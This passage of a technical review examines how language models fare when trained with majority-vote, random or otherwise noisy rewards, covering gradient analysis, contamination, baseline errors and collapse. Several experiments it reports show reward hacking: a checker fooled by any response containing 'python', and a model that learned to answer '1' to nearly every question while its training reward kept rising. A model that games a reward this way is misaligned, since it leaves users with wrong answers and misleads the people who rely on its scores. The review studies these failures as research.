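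These labels were fixed, whereas TTRL takes a new vote at every step and gets some of its labels right. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared TTRL with training on the true answers to the same test questions. The table shows the average accuracy of the model, Qwen2.5-7B, over 16 attempts.

| Test | Before training (%) | Majority labels (%) | True answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
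| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| AMC | 33.1 | 52.3 | 82.6 |
| MATH-500 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |

Majority labels produced about 67% of the possible gain on MATH-500 but only 26% on AIME. Although the last column isn't a fair test score, it shows that the wrong labels reduced the gain, an effect that was barely visible in Zuo and colleagues' similar comparison on MATH-500.

Yang and colleagues reject the claim that lucky hits are evidence of useful training. They argue that the reward encourages consistent answers, correct or not, and that this makes learning stop early. In their AIME run, the majority answer's share rose much faster than it did in training with true answers, and accuracy levelled off around step 125, once that share had reached its upper limit. The growing agreement also reduces lucky hits, because if every response gives the same wrong answer, m is 1 and reward accuracy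 for that question is zero.

### Adding up many questions

In each training step, the software calculates a change to the model's weights for every question in a batch and applies the sum of these changes, which Wilson and colleagues call the batch update. They argue that the effect of a wrong label depends on this sum.

Each change is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with billions of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

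Training adds together the updates from all the labels in a batch. A hundred updates of length 1 add up to length 100 if they all point in the same direction, but typically to only about 10 if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. Correct labels for different mathematics problems encourage some of the same habits, such as careful calculation, so their updates point partly in the same direction. If the errors caused by wrong labels are unrelated to each other, they will mostly cancel when the batch is large.

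This cancellation would not help if the model's answer to a question depended mainly on training on that same question, because a wrong label would still corrupt that answer. Wilson and colleagues found that training on a question has surprisingly little influence on its own answer. In a small test with eight questions, a training step on one question changed the model's output for that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step on another question did. In a batch of 64 to 128 questions, each question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for it.

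The first training batch contained 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. The batch update, calculated only from majority labels, still moved the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them. This figure is an estimate based on the slope at the starting weights, so the model's actual answers to those questions might not have changed.

The effect of correct labels on other questions can therefore outweigh a question's own wrong label.

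### Shrinkage, misdirection and error coherence

Let G_gold be the batch update that gold labels would give and G_mv the update from the majority vote on the same responses. The two can differ only because of questions whose majority answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_mv = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥

The number β is the shrinkage. If β is 0.2, the model moves only 80% as far in the gold direction as it would with gold labels, which is like training with a smaller step size. The arrow E⊥ is at right angles to the gold update and represents misdirection, a change that gold labels would not have made. With R for the length of E⊥ divided by the length of G_gold, the cosine between the two updates is

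cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

The size of the misdirection depends on error coherence, the degree to which the training errors from different questions push the model in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues measure it as an average, ρₑ, of how closely the errors from different pairs of questions align. Let ρ_g be the same average for the gold updates. For a batch of B questions, a fraction ε of which have wrong majority labels, they derive

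R² = ε × (sₑ²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here, sₑ is the typical size of one question's error and s_g the typical size of one question's gold update. If the errors are incoherent, ρₑ is zero and the formula becomes

R² = ε × (sₑ²/s_g²) / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

The denominator grows with batch size, so misdirection shrinks towards zero no matter how many labels are wrong. But if the errors share a direction, R cannot fall below ε(sₑ/s_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g), however large the batch.

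For example, suppose 60% of the labels are wrong, errors and gold updates are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02. The table shows R when the errors are incoherent and when they are as coherent as the gold updates.

| Questions in the batch | R with incoherent errors | R with coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 256 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 1,024 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Whether errors are coherent makes little difference with 16 questions. With 1,024, incoherent errors misdirect training only slightly, while coherent errors misdirect it almost as much as they did with 16.

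The claim that errors cancel at any error rate applies only to misdirection. Shrinkage can still remove most of the useful update. If a program flips each gold reward at random with probability ε, the average update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update. Flipping 20% of rewards leaves 60% of it, and flipping half leaves nothing. The factor 1 − 2ε is also Youden's index, J, for random flips, so the two analyses give the same result in this case. They differ for wrong majorities because J is negative on each affected question, while the batch update also includes the questions with correct labels.

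This may explain why the model in Zhu and Kang's experiment learned so little. Every label was wrong, so the model had no correct ones to learn from.

Wang, Wang and colleagues derive a less favourable result for wrong labels, a bound on how badly a model trained on majority preferences can perform. The bound includes a term proportional to the fraction of questions whose population mode is wrong, and more training data does not remove it. But the bound describes the worst case and does not account for errors that cancel, so actual training can do better.

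### How close the two updates are

To compare rewards fairly, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed version of each response's gradient, the direction of weight change that would make that response more likely. They could then score the same responses with different rewards and calculate the update each reward would produce.

Even gold updates point in somewhat different directions when they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions in half and compared the gold updates from the two halves, which gave them a benchmark for the majority-vote update. They also calculated a corrected cosine, which estimates how well the majority-vote and gold updates would agree with unlimited questions.

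| Model | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

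An estimated cosine can exceed 1, even though a true cosine cannot. For all five models, the results are consistent with the two updates pointing in the same average direction. The evidence is strongest for the smallest Qwen model and weaker for the Llama models, whose intervals are wide.

The errors also looked incoherent when the researchers measured them directly. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the gold updates from two questions was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the majority vote's errors, the average was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward.

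These comparisons leave out questions on which all responses deserve the same reward, because gold labels produce no update there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of the 256 questions in a batch. The model may never answer some of these correctly, and a wrong majority on them can still affect training. Including all 92 left the corrected cosine close to 1, at 0.985, but raised R from 0.43 to 0.75. The wrong labels on these questions added a lot of noise but did not appear to push the updates in a shared direction.

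### The same error rate with different results

In their clearest test, Wilson and colleagues kept the number of wrong rewards fixed and changed only which rewards were wrong. They corrupted gold rewards for responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two programs. One flipped rewards at random. The other marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct, so its errors favoured short responses on every question.

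| Reward | Wrong rewards (%) | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 9.8 | 1.003 |
| Flips by length | 9.7 | 0.773 |
| Random flips | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Flips by length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| Random flips | 30.8 | 1.036 |
| Flips by length | 31.4 | −0.129 |

With about 20% of the rewards wrong, random flips left the average direction unchanged, while flips based on length cut its cosine with the gold direction to 0.29. With about 30% wrong, the length-based reward pointed slightly away from the gold direction. Reward accuracy was the same for both methods at each error level, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

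The survey by Gupta and Joshi reaches a similar conclusion from other experiments. It describes one in which Qwen2.5-7B learned from rewards that were reversed on 40% of the questions, so that wrong responses were rewarded and correct ones were not. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. The other questions evidently outweighed the reversed ones. The result also depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions were reversed.

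In another experiment from the survey, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The model could use this trick on every question, and its accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean reward.

By the formula for R, errors that share a direction do less harm when they are small compared with the useful signal. Wilson and colleagues also tested a learned judge as the source of rewards. Its errors were even more coherent than those of the length-based flips, yet its corrected cosine was 0.982.

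### Repairing majorities on new problems

To see what happens over a training run rather than in individual updates, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the majority-vote reward and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the model's majority answer over 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66.

Some of this change is sampling variation. When the researchers compared two sets of 32 samples from the trained model, 7.3% of the wrong majorities in one set were right in the other. At that rate, about 5 of the 66 wrong majorities would have become right by chance, so training probably corrected around 8. Of the 68 correct majorities, 3 became wrong, fewer than expected from resampling alone.

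The training set contained one of the 134 problems word for word and close matches to two more, but leaving these three out made little difference to the repair rate. Most of the repairs must therefore have come from practice on other problems.

Some of what the model learned across questions may have been the answer format. A parallel run with gold labels started from the same model, and in its first step the program could not find a final answer in a third of the responses. Both rewards give such responses zero, so both train the model to finish and put its answer in a box, even when the majority label is wrong. This probably accounts for part of the early agreement between the two updates. It is unlikely to fully explain the repaired majorities, because the vote already excluded responses without a readable answer.

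### Where gold labels still win

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen3-4B-Base with gold labels improved it more than training with majority-vote rewards, although the two methods might be expected to produce equally good models if every majority-vote update points in nearly the same direction as the gold update. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 samples on all 500 MATH-500 problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with gold labels.

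The gap was much smaller for single responses, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 points with gold labels. Training on majority votes therefore produced about 90% of the gold-label gain in single-response accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gold-label gain in majority accuracy.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, which suggests that the problem is not simply errors failing to cancel within each batch. Another possible cause is a small error that persists from one step to the next. Over nine consecutive steps, the average cosine between the errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for gold updates. The combined error over T steps grew roughly in proportion to T^0.594, slightly faster than the T^0.540 found when the errors were reversed at random. That difference is unlikely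 to be chance (p = 0.005), but nine steps are too few to show what effect it would have over hundreds.

Majority labels are also most useful when they come from the current model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced them with majority answers from the original model. The old labels were nearly as accurate, with 33% correct instead of 35%, but they produced only 63% of the gold component of the update, compared with 98% for the current labels. Shafayat and colleagues had found that fixed labels worked about as well as fresh ones over a whole run. The two results are compatible if a smaller step in the right direction mainly slows learning.

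All the training runs in Wilson and colleagues' paper used one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and lasted no more than 26 steps. The researchers measured the gradients of the other four models but did not train them. Qwen models can improve even with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness, so the training results may not apply to other models.

### Misconceptions that affect many questions

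Wilson and colleagues predict that gold labels will have the greatest advantage over majority votes where the same error, such as a widely shared misconception, recurs across many questions. They have not tested this prediction.

A model can repeat an error across its samples for one question without making that error on other questions. Suppose a model usually says that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The majority vote will reward that mistake, but if the other questions in the batch are about algebra and chemistry, it should have little effect on the overall direction of training. By the same reasoning, there is little reason to expect training on those other questions to correct the mistake.

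Now suppose the model assumes that a country's largest city is always its capital, and it trains on hundreds of geography questions. Its majority answers will include Sydney for Australia, Toronto for Canada and Istanbul for Turkey. These wrong labels all reward the same assumption, so their effects add up, and a larger batch of similar questions will not help. Similarly, a set of travel problems could reinforce a model's mistake of always calculating average speed by averaging the speeds of the separate stages.

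Wilson and colleagues expect a similar problem when training returns to the same questions until errors accumulate. Their run used 5,120 of about 29,000 available problems in 20 steps, so it didn't need to repeat any. TTRL goes through a small test set many times. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during this kind of training, using three small models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

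Losses in accuracy depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate on 53.8% of the problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. These figures are not directly comparable with the 13 repaired majorities, because Lin and colleagues counted changes in accuracy on the training problems themselves. The figures still show that a model can do worse on many individual questions while its average score stays level or rises.

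Samples can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a misconception about the subject. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which majority-vote training led Qwen3-1.7B-Base to answer "1" to almost every mathematics question. The training reward kept rising because the samples agreed, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions for which "1" was correct.

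## How much of the measured gain comes from the vote

A model can score higher after majority-vote training for reasons other than the votes. Almost any reward might have improved how the model works through problems. The model might also have seen the test questions before, or have learned only to finish its responses within the length limit. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the reward, the questions or the baseline measurement while keeping the rest of the experiment the same.

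### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems and replaced the gold label with progressively worse signals. For the majority reward, they took one vote per question before training and kept the winning answers as labels throughout. For the wrong-label reward, they kept only the questions on which that vote was wrong. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table shows its gains after 300 steps.

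| Reward | A response scores 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority label | it matches the original model's majority answer over 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | it matches an incorrect majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains an answer box with something in it | 13.8 |

Majority labels beat rewards assigned by coin toss by less than 6 points, so about four fifths of the gain was available from a reward that contained no information. This makes the fact that majority labels came within 2 points of gold labels weaker evidence for the vote than it appears.

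Other model families responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with majority labels, wrong labels and the format reward. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with the format, wrong-label and random rewards, and OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with gold labels. On the AIME exams, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with gold and majority labels but not with the other rewards. This is what we would expect if majority answers carry real information, although results on 30 problems are noisy.

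Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models. It worked consistently on Qwen models but often produced no gain on others. Zuo and colleagues, however, reported a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for a Llama model. The disagreement may come from the settings, since Shao and colleagues kept the original settings for every model, and Zuo and colleagues had found that a poor choice of temperature or batch size could make TTRL fail.

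### How a coin toss can raise accuracy

Shao and colleagues trace much of the Qwen gain to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and predicted the output itself. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code eventually reached 95.6%, and accuracy rose along with it.

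Much of the same improvement was possible without training. Making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, which suggests that reinforcing an existing habit helps only when the habit leads to correct answers.

Random rewards do not favour code, so the preference for it must come from the training algorithm. These rewards raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, so on average their effects cancel. GRPO's clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further but still allows those that would lower it. A token that starts at 2% reaches this ceiling at 2.4%. A token that starts at 85% would have to reach 102%, which is impossible, so clipping never holds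 it back. Over many updates, the model's most common behaviour becomes more common.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer raised accuracy on average, though individual runs varied widely and a few ended with high scores by chance. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they make clipping their main explanation for the gains from random rewards. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not.

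Clipping probably isn't the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more uniform, but finds that greater uniformity is not enough to improve accuracy.

The wrong labels contained a little more information than random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the correct answer, so much of the reasoning behind them was sound, and that a response needed a readable answer to match any label. Some of the labels may also have been right. When Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers from a dataset of this kind, training on the rest did no better than training with a format reward.

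Newer evidence suggests that random rewards can help other model families too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens and set the reward by coin toss. When the prompt also contained an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was sharply different. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training included no problems and no correct answers to reward, so the model must already have been able to do most of what the test required.

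Majority-vote training with GRPO has the same clipping bias, and also a reward that favours common answers. A random-reward run therefore gives an estimate of how much a model would have gained without the majority-vote reward.

### Questions the model has seen before

Qwen's developers trained its models on huge amounts of web text, which includes the older competition problems and their solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorized such problems by giving them the first 60% of each question and checking whether they could supply the rest word for word.

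| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, even though the truncation removed what it was supposed to solve for. On LiveMathBench, whose questions were new, it answered 2.0% correctly. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same contrast between Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 on truncated questions.

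Memorisation could explain why random rewards work, because a memorised answer has a high probability and clipping favours outputs that are already probable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

To rule out memorised questions, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these at a time and validated it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards and wrong majority labels produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded when the expressions grew from 5 steps to 10. Rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined the model.

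Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason for the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500. The arithmetic test supports this only in part, because it differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. It requires long decimal calculations, and since the model almost never got one exactly right, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help on these calculations, even if the model had memorised nothing. The main experiments also tested only majority labels known to be wrong, not the ordinary majority vote, so they don't show whether a normal mixture of right and wrong majorities would have worked.

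The AIME exams allow a closer comparison because the 2025 problems are the same kind as the 2024 ones but appeared after Qwen2.5's release. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, gold labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 15.3 points, and the format, wrong-label and random rewards each raised it by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, gold labels kept a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The largest of these gains is equivalent to little more than one problem out of 30.

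If a model has memorised an answer through contamination, that answer will probably win the vote, and the pseudo-label will be correct. But the label is correct because the model has seen the solution, so a high score on old questions is a poor guide to how well voting would work on new ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems word for word, and TTRL's best-known result was a gain of about eight problems on the same exam.

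### Finishing in time and boxing the answer

Zuo and colleagues limited most models to 3,072 tokens per response, so a model could raise its score just by finishing sooner. The majority-vote reward encourages this even when the majority is wrong.

The effect is visible in an experiment in which Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately.

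| Difficulty level | Accuracy before → after (%) | Mean length before → after (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 → 71.2 | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 → 76.2 | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 → 76.3 | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 → 58.7 | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 → 39.2 | 1,751 → 985 |

Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on harder questions to the model's lack of relevant knowledge. The starting scores suggest another factor, because before training the model did worse on the easiest questions than on level 4, and its responses to the easiest questions were the longest. A failure to stop writing could explain this pattern, which a lack of mathematical ability would not produce.

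A rough calculation shows how large this effect might be. Suppose that, before training, the responses that finished on the easiest level averaged 624 tokens, as they did afterwards. For the overall average to be 2,339, about 70% of responses must have hit the limit. The correct answers would then all come from the other 30%, which would have been right about 86% of the time. On these assumptions, learning to stop could account for the entire rise to 71.2%. For the hardest level, the same calculation gives 37% of responses hitting the limit, and finishing them all would raise accuracy from 22.3% to about 35%, which is most of the rise to 39.2%.

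These figures probably overstate how much of the gain length explains. Models tend to finish early on questions that are easy for them, so the unfinished responses, if completed, would have been right less often than the finished ones. A model can also box its answer and then keep writing until it reaches the limit, and shortening such a response may not change its score.

The format reward in Shao and colleagues' experiment measures part of this effect directly. Before training, the grading program could read an answer in only 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses. Since 49.4% of all responses were correct, about 63% of the readable ones were correct. If every response had been readable and the same share had been correct, the score would have risen by about 13 points, close to the 13.8 points the format reward produced.

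Length and format do not explain all of the gain. Two reasoning models still gained about 10 points from TTRL with a limit of 32,768 tokens. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, majority-vote training also made the majority answers slightly more accurate, even though the vote excluded unreadable responses.

### Starting scores that are too low

A model's gain is its final score minus its starting score, so a starting score that is measured too low inflates the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. One was *Spurious Rewards*, another was about training on a single example, and three were about rewarding a model's own confidence. In most of the seven, the starting scores were well below those in Qwen's official releases or in standardised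 evaluations, and several trained models scored lower than the starting model does when properly tested.

Chandak and colleagues conclude that better testing could achieve the same improvements without changing any weights. They recommend the right prompt format, a better program for reading answers, the recommended temperature and a few worked examples in the prompt.

Shao and colleagues' tests show how much the starting score can depend on the prompt. When they replaced the usual instructions with *lorem ipsum*, meaningless Latin placeholder text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, higher than with any of the four sensible prompts they tried. Not every irrelevant prompt had the same effect. The share of readable answers rose by only about 5 points, so better formatting cannot explain most of the gain from *lorem ipsum*.

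Wu and colleagues found a related problem with chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The base Qwen2.5 models never learned to use these markers, and adding them lowered accuracy considerably. Much of the apparent MATH-500 gain from reinforcement learning only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its accuracy without the template.

Zuo and colleagues measured the same model at 46.7% before TTRL and 83.4% after. If 68.8% is a fairer starting point, the gain shrinks from about 37 points to about 15. The two groups used different sampling settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better prompt could have produced more than half of the improvement. TTRL's final score is still well above any score achieved by changing the prompt in these tests.

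Older results are less open to this objection. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM on its own majority answers, which does not involve clipping, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose by 17 points. Its prompt included worked examples both before and after training, so it had been shown what an answer should look like even before fine-tuning.

### Which models learn from their own votes

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. It tested three kinds of weak supervision: very few training questions, some wrong labels, and rewards that needed no labels, including the majority vote. To make sure there was something to learn, the study kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least one but not all of 16 attempts.

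Rahman and colleagues trained models on 1,024 questions with the majority-vote reward. Only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved, and they did so on both mathematics and science. The other models failed, or lost their early gains. The improvement in science makes it harder to attribute the whole gain to memorised mathematics problems. The failure of the Llama models conflicts with the gains Zuo and colleagues reported, but TTRL trains on the test questions, whereas Rahman and colleagues tested on different ones.

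For the wrong labels, Rahman and colleagues used each model's most frequent wrong answer, which is the kind of error a vote would make. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved when up to 70% of the labels were wrong. The Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong. On mathematics, a Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, so it evidently learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

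Rahman and colleagues compared how quickly two models learned with how much they improved, and the faster learner improved less. They recorded the step at which the training reward first came within 1% of its maximum, which they call saturation. Trained with gold labels for eight mathematics questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps to reach saturation and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7. The Llama model seems to have memorised the eight answers, while the Qwen model kept improving its method.

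The Llama model's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety is unlikely to explain why it didn't discover better methods. The two models did differ in what Rahman and colleagues call faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. As judged by a second language model, Llama's correct answers in mathematics followed from its reasoning much less often than Qwen's did.

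The researchers then tried to give a Llama model what it lacked. They trained some copies of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the copies on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning or only the finished solutions, and applied the majority-vote reward. Copies fine-tuned on full reasoning improved on the tests, and those also trained on the mathematical text improved most. The reward did not help copies fine-tuned on finished solutions or Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model.

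A Llama model can therefore learn from its own votes after suitable preparation, so the difference between the families probably comes from earlier training. But every reasoning example in that preparation had a verified correct answer, so the voting stage needed no labels only because an earlier stage had used them. The experiment also doesn't show that faithfulness was the cause, because the full-reasoning examples contained nearly four times as much text as the finished solutions and taught the model to work at greater length.

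### Controls for a convincing experiment

To show how much a model learns from its votes, researchers would need to train otherwise identical copies with different rewards and test them under conditions that rule out the simpler explanations:

- A random-reward copy shows what the training algorithm does without any information about the answers. It needs several runs, because random rewards can raise or lower a score by chance.
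- A format-only copy, which earns its reward for finishing and boxing any answer, shows how much of the gain comes from readable responses.
- Test questions written after the model's release rule out memorised solutions. A few hundred would be better than the 30 on an AIME paper.
- Several model families, with training settings tuned for each, show whether the result depends on one developer's training data.
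- The starting model needs a good prompt and a length limit that nearly all of its responses stay within. Reporting the share of unfinished responses before and after training would show whether the limit still affects the comparison.

Shao and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this standard. It compared majority labels with random and format rewards, covered ten models from three families and included AIME 2025. Its main weakness is the starting score of 49.4%, which a prompt of placeholder Latin text could raise by 19 points.

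## How consensus training entrenches errors and collapses

Most of the gains described so far came from short training runs or small sets of questions. Longer majority-vote training can fail in two ways. In entrenchment, the model becomes increasingly certain of the answer it first preferred on each question, right or wrong. In collapse, accuracy drops sharply while the training reward stays high or rises, and in the extreme case the model gives nearly the same answer to every question.

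For example, an entrenched model might always answer 9/8 to the biscuit question and 40 to the question about the cyclist's two stops. Both answers are wrong, but each depends on the question asked. A collapsed model might answer 1 to both. Entrenchment alone leaves a model about as accurate as its original majority vote, while collapse can bring its accuracy close to zero.

### How a lead becomes a certainty

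He and colleagues derive entrenchment from a common training objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. For a single question, the best possible update multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer has a share p before the update, its share afterwards is

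p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is the same as multiplying the majority's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the multiplier is 2.72. An answer with a 40% share has odds of 0.67. Three updates raise those odds to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4, which correspond to shares of 64%, 83% and 93%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer that started at 40% would rise just as fast.

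A β of 1 is a much heavier penalty than researchers normally use. With DeepSeekMath's value of 0.04, the multiplier would be about 72 billion, and after a single ideal update the model would almost always give the majority answer. Real updates move the model only part of the way to that ideal, and the paper's default training set-up has no KL penalty at all. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

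The theorem predicts that the majority answer's share approaches 100% as the updates continue. Responses that lead to the majority answer keep their probabilities relative to one another, so in theory the model can still word its solution in many ways.

The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its share by a meaningful amount. The paper tests both assumptions on four MATH-500 problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 responses per step. On all four, the majority answer kept its lead, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

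Ordinary runs in the same paper draw only eight responses per question. An answer that makes up 7% of the model's responses would be missing from more than half of these groups, so a different answer would often win the vote. The four-problem test confirms that a majority answer becomes more dominant when it stays the same from vote to vote, but it doesn't show that majorities are this stable in normal training.

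*Co-RL* (2026) avoids the first assumption for questions with two possible answers by averaging over all the ways a vote could go. If C of K responses give one answer, the size of the GRPO update is proportional to

√(C(K − C)) / K

and its direction favours whichever answer won. A five-to-two vote for one answer and a five-to-two vote for the other therefore push equally hard in opposite directions. The more probable answer wins such votes more often, so the average update strengthens it even though some individual votes go the other way.

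When all the responses agree, the advantages are zero and the second assumption fails, but this is harmless because the share can hardly rise further. A more serious problem for both assumptions is that the theorem treats each question as if training could adjust its answers separately. A real model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one can change the majority answer to another.

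### One question at a time

To see what happens without other questions in the training data, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 epochs. The reward was the model's average log-probability per token, a measure of its confidence in the response. This reward involves no voting, but like a majority vote, it favours what the model already tends to do.

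In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model more confident in its greedy answer without changing whether that answer was correct. In the other three, the greedy answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

In the two runs that ended well, the greedy answer started out wrong, but the highest-reward response was usually correct during training. Training therefore shifted the greedy answer toward the one that already earned the highest reward. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote could do the same on a question where the most probable single response is wrong but the majority answer is right.

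### Losing the other answers

As one answer takes over, the model's responses become less varied. He et al. found that the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, fell with both gold labels and majority-vote rewards, but faster with majority-vote rewards. The model also loses correct answers that it used to give occasionally, which lowers pass@k.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, observed this loss with rewards for confidence. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, using four confidence measures in place of the usual test cases. They left out majority voting because programs that do the same job can be written differently, which makes it hard to count them as the same answer. With the reward that favours a wide gap between the two most likely tokens, pass@32 on AIME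 2024 fell from 76.7% (23 problems) to 60.0% (18 problems) between steps 80 and 105.

The confidence rewards worked well at first. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, accuracy with one of them peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, while training with test cases reached 15.4% after 100 steps. The confidence-trained models then levelled off or declined, and the worst was at 9.3% by step 200. Within 100 steps, their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained with test cases. Their responses also contained more repetition.

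The early lead may partly reflect the 8,192-token limit, which favours a model that has learned to write less. When Jin and colleagues doubled the limit, the best two confidence rewards scored 14.0% and 14.7% at step 80, compared with 17.9% for training with test cases.

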